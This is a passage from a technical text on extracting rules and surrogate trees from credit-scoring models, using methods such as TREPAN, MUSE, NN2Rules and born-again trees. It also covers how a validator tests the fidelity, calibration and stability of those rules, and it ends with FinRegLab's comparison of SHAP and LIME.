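For the four-factor lender, a tree with no splits would approve everyone and be wrong for 16.4% of applicants. The best single split is on short history, with a gain ratio of 0.17. Changing it to "2 of {short history, high utilisation}" raises the ratio to 0.74, and adding any third factor lowers it again. The 12% of applicants who meet this condition are all declined, so that branch needs no further splits. The lender declines 5% of the other 88% for a delinquency and many inquiries, so f is 0.88 × 0.05, or 4.4%. A split on "2 of {delinquency, many inquiries}"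 separates them and completes the tree, with two splits and three leaves. A tree that split on one factor at a time would need at least six splits and seven leaves, because it would have to repeat the splits on delinquency and inquiries on different branches.

The stopping rule can hide a small group of refusals. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN stopped splitting a node once there was 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases there belonged to one class. In the example, exactly 95% of applicants at the second node are approved, so TREPAN would usually split it. If only 10% of applicants had many inquiries, instead of 25%, the lender would approve 98% of the applicants at that node, and TREPAN could stop there and approve them all. The tree would agree with the model on 98.2% of applicants but omit the rule about delinquency and inquiries, which would account for about one in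 eight of the lender's refusals. A validator who cares about rare refusals should set a stricter tolerance.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks, limiting each tree to 15 splits. They compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the real outcomes.

| Task | TREPAN's fidelity to the network | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
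| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

The trees TREPAN extracted were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, though the difference was not statistically significant for DNA promoters. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 splits and C4.5's averaged 155, although TREPAN's splits were more complicated. These figures are mainly of historical interest, because the networks had one hidden layer of at most 40 units. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, also applied TREPAN to ensembles of networks, to a network that predicted exchange rates and to one that controlled lifts.

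### Active sampling from a model of the data

TREPAN draws each input separately, as LIME does, so it too can query the network about a 22-year-old with a 20-year credit history. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, tried to make the artificial cases more realistic by first fitting a mixture of bell curves to the training data. Each curve describes a cluster of similar cases, such as young applicants with short histories or older applicants with long ones. Drawing a whole case from one cluster keeps age and history roughly consistent.

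The algorithm then grows a tree greedily. At each node, it draws new cases from the part of the mixture that satisfies the conditions on the path to that node, gets the black-box model's outputs for them and chooses the best split. Bastani and colleagues call this active sampling because the algorithm chooses its queries to suit the node it is about to split. They prove that, as the number of samples grows, the tree converges to the one the same greedy procedure would build if it had the model's output for every input.

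This result rules out sampling error as a lasting problem, but the tree the method converges to may still approximate the model poorly. A tree with few leaves may be unable to represent the model, and a greedy procedure may choose the wrong splits. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) lists active sampling among the methods that do not guarantee a faithful tree.

### BETA and MUSE

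Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues score entire rule sets and search for the best one, which gives the user more control over the result than growing a tree one split at a time. They introduced the approach as BETA (Black Box Explanations through Transparent Approximations) in 2017 and developed it into MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations) in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (2019).

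Both methods produce rules on two levels. The outer condition picks out a group of cases, and the inner rules describe how the model treats that group. For the four-factor lender, the result could be:

- If history is short: decline if utilisation is high; decline if there is a delinquency and many inquiries.
- If history is long: decline if there is a delinquency and many inquiries.

A user can choose which inputs appear in the outer conditions. A validator concerned about people new to credit could ask for groups based on length of credit history, as here, even though grouping by another input might give a shorter description.

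MUSE starts with a pool of conditions that are common in the data and combines them into candidate rules. It then looks for the set that maximises a weighted sum of five quantities:

| Quantity | What MUSE prefers |
|---|---|
| Disagreement | Few cases in which a rule and the black-box model give different outputs |
| Rule overlap | Few cases that satisfy more than one rule |
| Cover | Many cases that satisfy at least one rule |
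| Number of conditions | Few conditions in total |
| Feature overlap | Few inputs that appear in both outer conditions and inner rules |

The user also sets limits on the number of rules, the length of the longest rule and the number of groups. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so MUSE uses a local search that is guaranteed to reach at least a fixed fraction of the best possible score.

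The weights affect what the reader learns about the model. In the four-factor example, dropping the rules about delinquency and inquiries would remove more than half of the conditions and increase disagreement by only 4.4 percentage points. With a heavy enough weight on brevity, MUSE would select the shorter set, which would omit the lender's second reason for refusing people. The lender should therefore report the weights along with the rules.

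MUSE measures disagreement on a fixed set of records. Vidal and Ferry call surrogates of this kind empirical, because they only have to agree with the model on a finite set of cases. MUSE can therefore make the same mistake as the "under 25" surrogate.

### Neural networks for credit in 2003

In a 2003 study, Baesens and colleagues tried both routes on the German Credit data and two larger credit data sets from lenders in the Benelux countries. They compared TREPAN with two other extraction methods. Neurorule uses the network's internal structure, and Nefclass trains a special network to produce fuzzy rules with conditions such as "income is low".

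Neurorule first removes connections from the trained network as long as the network stays accurate. It then groups each hidden unit's activations into a few levels. It derives one set of rules linking these levels to the network's output and another linking the inputs to the levels, then combines the two sets into rules that go directly from inputs to output.

Neurorule and TREPAN produced small rule sets or trees that classified new applicants well compared with C4.5 and logistic regression. Nefclass was less accurate. Baesens and colleagues then rewrote the rules as decision tables, which list every combination of the relevant conditions with its outcome. A loan officer can look up an applicant in the table, and a validator can see at once whether any combination is missing or has contradictory outcomes.

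The study showed that a readable summary of a credit network was possible, but Neurorule's rules described a pruned network, which was easier to summarize because it had lost most of its connections and inputs. A lender that keeps using the unpruned network also has to show that pruning did not change the decisions. Comparing accuracy on repayment records is not enough to show this, because equally accurate models can decline different people.

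### Exact rules from a neural network

NN2Rules avoids approximation. It works on networks with the ReLU activation function, which outputs a unit's weighted sum when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The network up to its final step is therefore linear within any region of the inputs where the same units have positive sums.

The algorithm goes through the network layer by layer. For each unit in the first layer, it finds every combination of input values that makes the unit active or inactive, and records the linear function that applies. For a unit in a later layer, it combines the conditions from the incoming units, adds up their linear functions and works out when the total is positive. At the output, the conditions that give a positive total become the rules for a positive classification.

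Lal and Mithal tested the method on networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. The full rules matched the network on every case, as they must. A shorter version kept only the rules that applied to at least one training case:

| Data set | Possible input combinations | Full rules | Shorter version | Fidelity of the shorter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
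| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

12,802 rules are too many to read as an explanation, and these networks had only nine hidden units. The shorter version is easier to handle but loses the guarantee, which a validator may need most on cases the network gets wrong. On those cases in the Nursery test set, the shorter rules agreed with the network only 53% of the time. Lal and Mithal also compared NN2Rules with TREPAN, but their simplified TREPAN used only the training data and generated no artificial cases, so little can be concluded about the original algorithm.

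Some of the length comes from the way NN2Rules constructs its rules. To save time, it processes the inputs in a fixed order, and a rule can include an input only if it also includes all the earlier ones. Suppose the order for the four-factor lender is history, utilisation, delinquency, inquiries. The rule about history and utilisation stays the same, but the rule about delinquency and inquiries must also include the first two inputs, so it becomes three rules, one for each combination of history and utilisation that the other rule does not cover.

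The method also requires every input to be categorical. A network that uses exact income would have to be retrained on income bands. The rules would then be exact for the retrained network, not for the one the lender uses.

### An equivalent tree for an ensemble

Lenders are more likely to use boosted trees than small neural networks. Vidal and colleagues search for a "born-again" tree, the smallest single decision tree that classifies every possible input the same way as an ensemble. Size can mean the tree's depth, its number of leaves, or its depth with ties broken by the number of leaves.

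Their algorithm uses the fact that an ensemble changes its output only at the thresholds in its own trees. These thresholds divide the inputs into cells, and the output is constant within each cell. If input j has |Hⱼ| different thresholds, the number of cells is

(|H₁| + 1) × (|H₂| + 1) × … × (|Hₚ| + 1)

for p inputs. The four-factor lender has one threshold per input and therefore 16 cells. An ensemble with 10 inputs and 20 thresholds for each has about 17 trillion.

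The algorithm then finds the smallest depth Φ for each rectangular block of cells. If every cell in a block has the same class, Φ is 0. Otherwise, it considers each possible split and takes the best:

Φ(block) = minimum over all splits of [1 + max(Φ(left part), Φ(right part))]

The algorithm stores the answer for every block it has solved, and uses bounds to skip splits that cannot improve on the best one found so far. For the four-factor lender, the best depth is 4, since some applicants can be classified only after all four questions.

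Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the ensemble. Even checking whether a given tree gives the same output as an ensemble on every input is NP-hard, so a bank can't assume it can easily verify a supplier's claim that a tree is equivalent to a boosted model. By contrast, Vidal and Ferry point out that comparing two single trees is quick because it only requires comparing their leaves.

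The algorithm nevertheless found provably optimal trees for many practical data sets. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that on larger problems the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster heuristic version also guarantees an equivalent tree, but not the smallest one. Even the smallest tree may be too big to read. In the worst case, its depth equals the sum of the original trees' depths, so 100 trees of depth 3 could require a path of 300 questions. Vidal and colleagues say that this usually happens only in examples constructed to produce it.

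An equivalent tree can't make the "under 25" mistake, because it gives the same decision as the model for every possible applicant. It still doesn't show which factor matters most. A tree for the four-factor lender can start with either credit history or delinquency and match the model exactly, so the first question isn't necessarily the most important.

Some researchers give up part of this guarantee to get a simpler result. Vidal and Ferry suggest requiring equivalence only for plausible inputs, such as those in regions that contain real data. They also describe a 2025 method that keeps a smaller ensemble instead of a single tree. It removes and reweights trees, searches for an input on which the old and new ensembles disagree, corrects the weights and repeats until no such input exists. Two extensions from 2026 limit the guarantee to realistic inputs, and one also requires the original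 ensemble to be confident. For a lender, the confidence requirement could exclude applicants close to the cut-off from the guarantee.

### Selecting rules from an ensemble

Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is already a rule, so another approach is to select a few good rules from the thousands in an ensemble. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, do this with integer programming, a form of optimisation in which the variables are whole numbers. Each rule j has a variable zⱼ, which is 1 if the method selects the rule and 0 if not. The aim is to maximise

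λ · Σ φⱼzⱼ − (1 − λ) · Σ ξⱼzⱼ

where φⱼ is the rule's stability, measured by how many of its splits also occur in the ensemble's other rules, ξⱼ is its number of errors, and λ sets the balance between them. Every training case must satisfy exactly one selected rule, and the user limits the number of rules.

Bonasera and Carrizosa extracted up to four rules from forests of 500 shallow trees on 14 classification data sets, including FICO credit data. Their rules disagreed with the forest on 10.7% of test cases on average, compared with 5.4% for an older method called SIRUS. Their method did better on what they call internal fidelity, with rules that shared at least one condition with 35.5% of the trees, compared with 6.4% for SIRUS. But a single shared condition is weak evidence that the rules represent how the forest decides.

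*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024) uses answer set programming, in which the user states the requirements for a solution and a solver finds one that meets them. A validator could exclude rules that apply to fewer than 5% of applicants, limit the total number of conditions, or ask for rules that share few conditions. In the experiments, the solver searched for short, accurate rules with wide coverage.

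The table compares their rules with those of RuleFit, which selects rules with a penalised linear model. Both sets of rules describe random forests trained on public credit data. Recall is the share of the cases in the forest's target class that the rules also put there.

| Credit data | Takemura and Inoue: rules | Agreement | Recall | RuleFit: rules and linear terms | Agreement | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
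| Australia | 1.0 | 81% | 66% | 51 | 96% | 95% |
| Germany | 2.0 | 85% | 25% | 393 | 81% | 83% |
| Taiwan | 1.8 | 91% | 36% | 110 | 98% | 98% |

One or two rules are easy to read, but on the Taiwanese data they missed almost two thirds of the customers the forest predicted would default. Results were similar for a LightGBM model of the same data, with 93% agreement but only 44% recall. RuleFit found nearly all the predicted defaulters, but a reader would have to add up the weights of about 110 rules and terms.

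Both selection methods judge candidate rules by how well they predict real outcomes, not by how well they match the ensemble. The result is therefore not strictly a surrogate, and the methods penalize rules that describe the ensemble's mistakes. Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that they left fidelity out of their selection criteria and say that adding it could improve the results. A validator who uses either method should first replace the real outcomes with the ensemble's outputs.

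### Merging local explanations

A lender that has already produced many local explanations can try to combine them into a global one. Submodular pick, an early version introduced with LIME, chooses a varied set of explanations that together include the most important features. GLocalX, which Setzu and colleagues published in 2021, starts with local rules, such as those from LORE, and repeatedly merges similar sets of them into more general rules. It works only with rules and only for classification.

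Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) observe in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that many local explanations are redundant, because one applicant's explanation often works for others. Their method calculates how well each local explanation predicts the model's output for every case in the data. It then builds a small set by repeatedly adding the explanation that most improves the result. The user can aim for high coverage, low average error, or a balance of the two. Coverage is the share of cases for which at least one chosen explanation predicts the model's output within a set tolerance. When the target is coverage, the procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best coverage possible with the same number of explanations.

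In tests on 12 data sets, about five explanations often matched the model as closely as the full set of 500. None of the data sets concerned lending decisions. ExplainReduce took seconds on data that took GLocalX hundreds or thousands of seconds, and the two were about equally faithful when both used LORE's rules. Seppäläinen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from that result, since LORE's rules were already weak predictors.

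Linear explanations can preserve something that rules lose. Two are enough to reproduce the four-factor lender's score exactly:

- If history is short: 4 for high utilisation, 3 for a delinquency and 2.5 for many inquiries.
- If history is long: 3 for a delinquency and 2.5 for many inquiries.

Unlike the two decline rules, these would remain correct if the lender changed its cut-off. But they work only because each comes with a condition that shows when to use it, and ExplainReduce does not produce such conditions. For a new applicant, it finds the most similar case in the training data and uses that case's explanation. If that case had a long history and the new applicant had a short one, the explanation would leave out high utilisation, and the predicted score could be too low by 4.

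## Testing whether extracted rules match the model

Most of the methods in the previous section produce rules that only approximate the model, so a validator has to find out how often the two disagree, and for whom. The test has four steps:

1. Measure fidelity on cases that the extraction method did not use.
2. Break the result down by the model's decision, by region of the inputs and by distance from the cut-off.
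3. Compare it with the fidelity of shorter and longer rule sets.
4. Extract the rules again from new samples and see whether they change.

These steps compare the rules with the model's outputs, so the validator can use recent applicants who have not yet repaid or defaulted on their loans.

### Overall fidelity

Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, warn that high fidelity on the training data may not carry over to new cases. An extracted tree can overfit its training data, just as an ordinary predictive model can.

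Suppose a method extracts only one rule from the four-factor lender's model: "decline if history is short and utilisation is high". For 1,000 held-out applicants with the usual frequencies, the results would be:

| | Rule declines | Rule approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model declines | 120 | 44 | 164 |
| Model approves | 0 | 836 | 836 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The rule agrees with the model on 956 applicants, or 95.6%. This sounds better than it is, because a surrogate that approved everyone would already agree on 83.6%. A fairer measure is how much of the remaining gap the rule closes:

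gap closed = (fidelity − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.956 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 73%

The baseline matters when a lender compares published results. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, fitted surrogate trees with at most three levels of splits to boosted models of four credit data sets. The table uses the share of records in the larger class as a rough baseline:

| Credit data | Larger class | Fidelity | Gap closed |
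|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 93.3% | 98.3% | 75% |
| Australian Credit Approval | 55.5% | 90.5% | 79% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 77.9% | 92.1% | 64% |
| South German Credit | 70.0% | 76.7% | 22% |

The Australian surrogate has much lower fidelity than the one for Give Me Some Credit but closes slightly more of the gap between its baseline and perfect fidelity. The South German surrogate does little better than always giving the same answer. These baselines use real outcomes, but they should use the boosted models' own outputs. If a model predicts default less often than it occurs, its correct baseline would be higher, and its surrogate would close less of the gap.

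### Where the rules and the model disagree

In all 44 disagreements in the example, the model declines someone the rule does not. These are about 27% of the people the model declines, so the rule's recall, in the terms used for the credit experiments in the previous section, is 73%. Its precision is 100%, because the model declines everyone the rule declines.

Precision can also be low, even when overall agreement and recall are high. On census data, Takemura and Inoue found that RuleFit agreed with a random forest on 96% of people and identified everyone the forest classed as earning more than $50,000. But the forest agreed on only 5% of the people RuleFit placed in that class. For two-class problems, Bastani and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The one-rule surrogate scores 0.85. A validator should still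 check precision and recall separately, because leaving out a real reason for refusal is a different mistake from adding a false one.

Breaking the result down further shows which applicants the rule gets wrong:

| Applicants | Share of all applicants | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 30% | 97% |
| Long history | 70% | 95% |
| Delinquency | 20% | 78% |
| Many inquiries | 25% | 82% |
| Delinquency and many inquiries | 5% | 12% |
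| Score within 0.5 of the cut-off | 20.4% | 100% |
| Score 2.0 above the cut-off | 4.4% | 0% |

Splitting applicants by credit history reveals almost nothing. Splitting them by delinquency suggests a problem, but the validator has to split by both delinquency and inquiries to see how serious it is. A validator who doesn't know which combinations to try can fit a second small tree that predicts where the rules and the model disagree. A search over many regions will find some with high disagreement by chance, so the validator should check the result on applicants not used in the search. Regions can also be demographic groups.

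The last two rows concern the distance from the cut-off of 3.5. Disagreements usually cluster near a cut-off, where a small error in the surrogate can reverse the decision. Here the rule matches the model on every close case but not on applicants who score 5.5. A disagreement this far from the cut-off is a sign that the rules have left out a reason, rather than just misplaced a boundary slightly.

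Accurate estimates for small groups require large samples. With 1,000 held-out applicants, the 95% margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points for overall fidelity but nearly 7 points for recall, because recall is estimated from only 164 refusals. To enlarge the sample, the validator can query the model about additional artificial applicants, provided they are realistic.

With repayment records, a validator can also measure agreement separately for the cases the model got right and wrong. Lal and Mithal fitted a simplified version of TREPAN to a neural network that judged whether cars were acceptable to buyers. It agreed with the network on 95.1% of the test cases, but on only 38.5% of those the network got wrong. The network was wrong on less than 4% of the test cases, so the second figure is based on very few cars. On the Adult Income data the fall was smaller, from 94.9% to 85.5%. Lal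 and Mithal suggest that a network's errors come from false patterns or patterns learned from too few examples, and that a surrogate trained on the same data is poorly suited to reproducing them. A validator therefore can't assume that rules that match a model on most cases also reproduce its mistakes.

### Fidelity and the number of rules

For the four-factor lender, no rules give a fidelity of 83.6%, one rule gives 95.6% and two give 100%. Real models rarely reach 100% so soon. State and colleagues also explained a boosted model of the Adult Income data with trees of different depths:

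| Maximum depth | Maximum number of leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 92.1% |
| 4 | 16 | 94.0% |
| 5 | 32 | 94.8% |

The first extra level adds 1.9 percentage points of fidelity and the second adds 0.8, although each doubles the tree's maximum number of leaves. State and colleagues found that at greater depths the number of leaves kept growing exponentially while fidelity levelled off.

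The rule lists that Lal and Mithal extracted from neural networks show how much this trade-off varies. They sorted the rules by how many training cases each one covered, then measured fidelity as they added more of the list. The first rules accounted for most of the fidelity, but fidelity rose much more steeply for some data sets than for others. That is why the shorter version of the Adult Income list, described in the previous section, kept nearly all its fidelity, while the cars list lost more after dropping far fewer rules. Exactness also made the full Adult list about seven times as long as a list that memorised every distinct positive case in the training data.

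A large tree does not guarantee high fidelity. Johansson and colleagues extracted trees from neural networks trained on 25 public data sets. The tree for the German Credit data was the largest, more than three times the average size, yet it matched its network's predictions on only 82% of held-out cases.

Before choosing a rule-set size, the validator should plot how closely the rules match the model as more are added. If the curve flattens early, a short rule set matches the model almost as well as a long one. If it is still rising at the longest list a person can read, that suggests the model has no short, accurate summary. Rule length also matters because ten rules with eight conditions each are harder to check than twenty with two. Plotting recall on refusals in the same way would show whether the added rules cover more refusals or only improve the match on approvals.

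### Calibrated fidelity

A surrogate tree's average agreement with the model across all applicants is a poor guide to how far to trust the rule that applies to one of them. Each leaf can also have its own estimate of agreement, which is the share of its training cases for which the model gave the same answer as the leaf. Johansson and colleagues found that these estimates were too high by 6 percentage points on average and by 7.5 points on the German Credit data. Overestimates are to be expected because the algorithm chooses splits that make the leaves as uniform as possible on those same cases.

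They corrected the estimates with a technique called Venn-Abers prediction, which uses a separate set of calibration cases:

1. The tree gives every calibration case a score, such as the share of training cases in its leaf that the model declined.
2. The method adds the new applicant to the calibration set as a refusal and fits a step function that relates scores to the model's decisions and never falls as the score rises.
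3. It repeats the fit with the applicant as an approval.
4. The two probabilities for the applicant become the ends of an interval.

If k of a leaf's n calibration cases agree with the leaf's answer, the interval for agreement runs from k/(n + 1) to (k + 1)/(n + 1), unless the step function merges the leaf with a neighbour. If 19 out of 20 cases agree, the interval is 90.5% to 95.2%. If 836 out of 880 agree, it is 94.9% to 95.0%. The width shows how much one additional case could change the estimate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for 19 out of 20 would be much wider, from about 75% to almost 100%.

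To test the calibration, Johansson and colleagues grouped cases by their estimated fidelity and calculated the average gap between the estimate and the actual agreement in each group. Calibration reduced this gap from 6.4 to 1.8 percentage points on average, but slightly increased it on a few data sets where the estimates were already accurate. On the German Credit data, the average interval was 82.2% to 84.5%, and the actual fidelity was 82.7%.

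One of their examples is a deep network that predicts whether a molecule inhibits a certain enzyme. A leaf defined by a single chemical property had an interval of 96.1% to 100%. Another leaf had an interval of 45.1% to 65.6%, and they labelled it "Indecisive" instead of giving it an answer. The network might still predict well for those molecules, but the tree captured no simple pattern in its predictions.

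Calibration doesn't detect differences within a leaf. In the four-factor example, the one-rule surrogate approves 880 of the 1,000 applicants and matches the model on 836 of them, so an interval around 95% is accurate for the leaf. But it disagrees with the model on all of the other 44, who have both a delinquency and many inquiries. To find them, a validator has to split the results by inputs that the surrogate ignores.

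### Repeated extractions

A method that draws new samples may produce a different tree each time it runs. Bastani and colleagues measured this on a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. They extracted ten trees and calculated the share of corresponding nodes that used the same input and threshold. With 2,000 samples per split, the average was 52% for their method and 22% for an older one that generates few new cases deep in the tree. With 20,000 samples, the figures rose to 67% and 25%.

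Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, attribute the instability of extracted trees to splits that are almost equally good. A slightly different sample can put a different input near the top of the tree, which changes every split below it. They note that people's understanding of a model may therefore depend more on the particular sample than on the model.

Their remedy is to generate enough cases at each node for a new sample to be likely to select the same split. The method compares two candidates by the Gini index, which measures how mixed the model's outputs remain after a split. If Δ is the difference between their indices, the better split is reliable enough when

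|Δ| > z · √(2v/n)

where n is the number of generated cases and v is the estimated variance of the difference for a single case. The 2 appears because both the current sample and a future one are random. For a 5% risk of choosing the other split, z is 1.645. With several candidates, the method adds up the risks of all the alternatives.

If the test fails, the formula also gives the sample size needed. If the observed difference with 1,000 cases is exactly one standard error, √(2v/n), the method needs about 1,000 × 1.645², or 2,700 cases. If the difference is only a tenth of a standard error, it needs about 270,000. No sample is large enough to break an exact tie, so Zhou and colleagues set an upper limit on the number of cases and accept the current best split when they reach it. A validator should record which splits the method settled this way, because their order has no meaning.

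The definition of a change also matters. State and colleagues trained a tree on each half of the Adult Income data and compared the rules for the same person. The rules were identical except that the threshold for capital gains was 5,095.5 in one and 5,119 in the other. Under the measure that Bastani and colleagues used, this would be a mismatch, though it would affect few people. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) instead groups trees as equivalent if they split on the same inputs at the same nodes, whatever the thresholds. It then takes the best tree from each group and tests on newly generated cases whether one structure is reliably better than the others.

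Trees with different structures can also make identical decisions, as the previous section showed, so the validator should compare the trees' outputs as well as their splits. Zhou and colleagues add that an arbitrary structure matters less if the tree replaces the model, because the tree itself then makes the decisions. A tree meant to explain another model, however, has to be reproducible.

### Agreement in outputs and agreement in reasons

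Everything so far measures what Bonasera and Carrizosa call external fidelity, which is agreement between the two models' outputs. Internal fidelity is agreement in how the models reach those outputs, and corresponds to what earlier sections called faithfulness.

Correlated inputs are the main reason a surrogate can match a model's decisions without using the same inputs. The surrogate in the first section that used "under 25" in place of short credit history matched every decision because the two inputs coincided in the records. Even if they differed for 1% of applicants, independently of the other factors, the age-based rules would still agree with the model on 99.6% of applicants. An extraction method could return the age-based rules from one sample and the credit-history rules from the next, and a held-out test of ordinary size could hardly distinguish them.

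Repeating the extraction may not expose the error either, because the method may choose age every time. The validator has to change one input and hold the others fixed. Changing only age would reverse the surrogate's decision for the 38% of applicants who have high utilisation but not both a delinquency and many inquiries, yet it would never change the model's decision. Some of the altered applicants will be unrealistic, but they are useful here because ordinary records contain too few cases that distinguish the two explanations.

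A common measure of internal fidelity compares how the surrogate and the model rank their inputs by importance. Bonasera and Carrizosa mention Kendall's τ, which is the share of input pairs that the two rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite order. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes another approach, which compares attributions such as SHAP values from the surrogate and the model.

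Such comparisons can go wrong if the two models have different kinds of output. The table gives the average Shapley attribution of each factor across all the four-factor lender's applicants, relative to someone with no adverse factors:

| Factor | Attribution to the model's score | Attribution to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 0.24 | 5.85% |
| High utilisation | 0.24 | 5.85% |
| Delinquency | 0.60 | 2.35% |
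| Many inquiries | 0.625 | 2.35% |

Delinquency and inquiries matter most to the score, partly because each raises it on its own. Short history and high utilisation matter most to the decision, because together they cause more refusals. The two decline rules reproduce the decision column exactly, but a validator who compared them with the score column would conclude that their ranking of the factors was almost backwards. A valid comparison therefore requires both rankings to describe the same output.

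Different measures of internal fidelity can also conflict. In Bonasera and Carrizosa's classification tests, SIRUS's rules shared conditions with the fewest trees, yet SIRUS was the best of the four methods at selecting the forest's most important inputs. In their regression tests, it came last on both measures. Importance rankings omit interactions, so two models could have identical rankings but combine the inputs differently. Changing inputs and comparing how the rules' and the model's outputs change is a more direct test.

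### When the rules fail for a region

If the rules' predictions differ from the model's too often for some group, the validator can ask for a deeper tree in that region. An extraction method can generate more applicants of that kind, query the model and look for further splits. For the one-rule surrogate, this would quickly produce the missing rule about delinquency and inquiries. For surrogates of random forests, Zhou and colleagues offer a test of whether the forest's predictions within a leaf differ by more than the forest's own sampling error. If they do, another split could capture a real difference. Their experiments suggest that trees of the usual depth leave out much of what a forest has learned. After any repair, the validator needs new held-out cases, because it used the old ones to decide where to repair the tree.

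Further splits may make the rules too long to read. The lender can then keep the short version and report which decisions the rules get wrong, along with the overall fidelity. For example, the lender could write, "These rules reproduce every approval but miss 27% of refusals, all for applicants with a delinquency and many recent inquiries." A reader learns much more from this than from "95.6% fidelity" alone.

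Another option is to withhold the rules where they are unreliable. State and colleagues let the user set a minimum agreement for a leaf, below which their tool gives no rule. They tried this on 100 cases from the Adult Income data:

| Maximum depth | Minimum agreement | Cases with a rule | Average precision of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 81% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 95% | 70% | 97.9% |
| 5 | 80% | 92% | 96.7% |
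| 5 | 95% | 76% | 98.8% |

Raising the minimum from 80% to 95% removed the rules for another 11 to 16 people in every 100 and made the remaining rules only slightly more precise.

Requiring a minimum agreement in each leaf would not have caught the problem in the four-factor example, because the leaf that contains all 44 missed refusals agrees with the model 95% of the time. The lender can instead compare the rules' answer with the model's for each applicant and withhold the rule whenever they differ. This takes one query per applicant and catches every differing answer, but it doesn't catch cases where the rules match the model's answer for the wrong reason. With this check, the lender would have no rule for the 44 applicants and would have to find the reasons for their refusals by another method.

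## What experiments comparing the two approaches have found

Researchers have often compared several explanation methods on the same models, and no method has performed best every time. The ranking depends on the model, the test cases and the measure of fidelity. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and none used a model that was making real lending decisions.

### FinRegLab's study of credit card applicants

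In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, to test explanation tools on the records of US credit card applicants. They knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools under consumer lending rules.

A credit bureau supplied records of people who had applied for a card between November 2011 and May 2012. The team trained its models on about 313,000 applicants and tested them on about 338,000 others. The models predicted serious default on any credit card within 24 months of opening a new one. About 15% of the test applicants with known outcomes defaulted. The team built four models:

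| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen non-defaulter. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Seven companies that sell explanation tools took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five supplied reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. For each of 3,000 refused applicants, each of these nine tools had to identify the four inputs that contributed most to the refusal. The researchers counted an applicant as refused if the boosted model's predicted probability of default was above 10%.

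Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusal, so the researchers devised two indirect tests. In the nearest-neighbour test, which resembles sufficiency, they looked for other applicants with similar values on the four named inputs. If the model would approve many of these people, something other than the four inputs must have contributed to the refusal. In the perturbation test, which resembles comprehensiveness, they changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted probability of default fell. They used four randomly chosen inputs as a benchmark for both tests.

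The table gives average results for the two models with 652 inputs and for the logistic regression. The SHAP rows cover the four tools that chose the inputs with the largest positive attributions.

| Model | Source of the four inputs | Similar applicants approved (lower is better) | Change in predicted default | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 652 inputs | SHAP | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
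| 652 inputs | LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| 652 inputs | Random choice | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression | SHAP | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
| Logistic regression | Random choice | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

On the larger models, SHAP did much better than LIME, which on average was only slightly better than a random choice. On the logistic regression, LIME did better than SHAP in the perturbation test. Blattner and Spiess suggest that LIME may do well there because it relies on a linear approximation.

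Even with the best tool, changing the four inputs it chose reversed only 15% of refusals by the larger models. The figure could be low even if a tool chose the right inputs, because each input in a model with hundreds of them may have only a small effect, and many of the applicants may have been far above the 10% cut-off.

Some of the difference between SHAP and LIME may come from how the tools ranked the inputs. Two other SHAP tools ranked inputs by the absolute size of their attributions, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the predicted risk. Such a tool can list an input that counted in the applicant's favour, which can't be a reason for refusal. With these two tools, the larger models approved between 15% and 24% of similar applicants, compared with 3% to 6% for the SHAP tools in the table. Two of the three LIME tools also ranked by absolute size, and the best LIME result was 20%.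 The averages therefore don't show how much of LIME's poor performance was due to LIME itself. A lender using either method should check the sign of an attribution before giving it as a reason.

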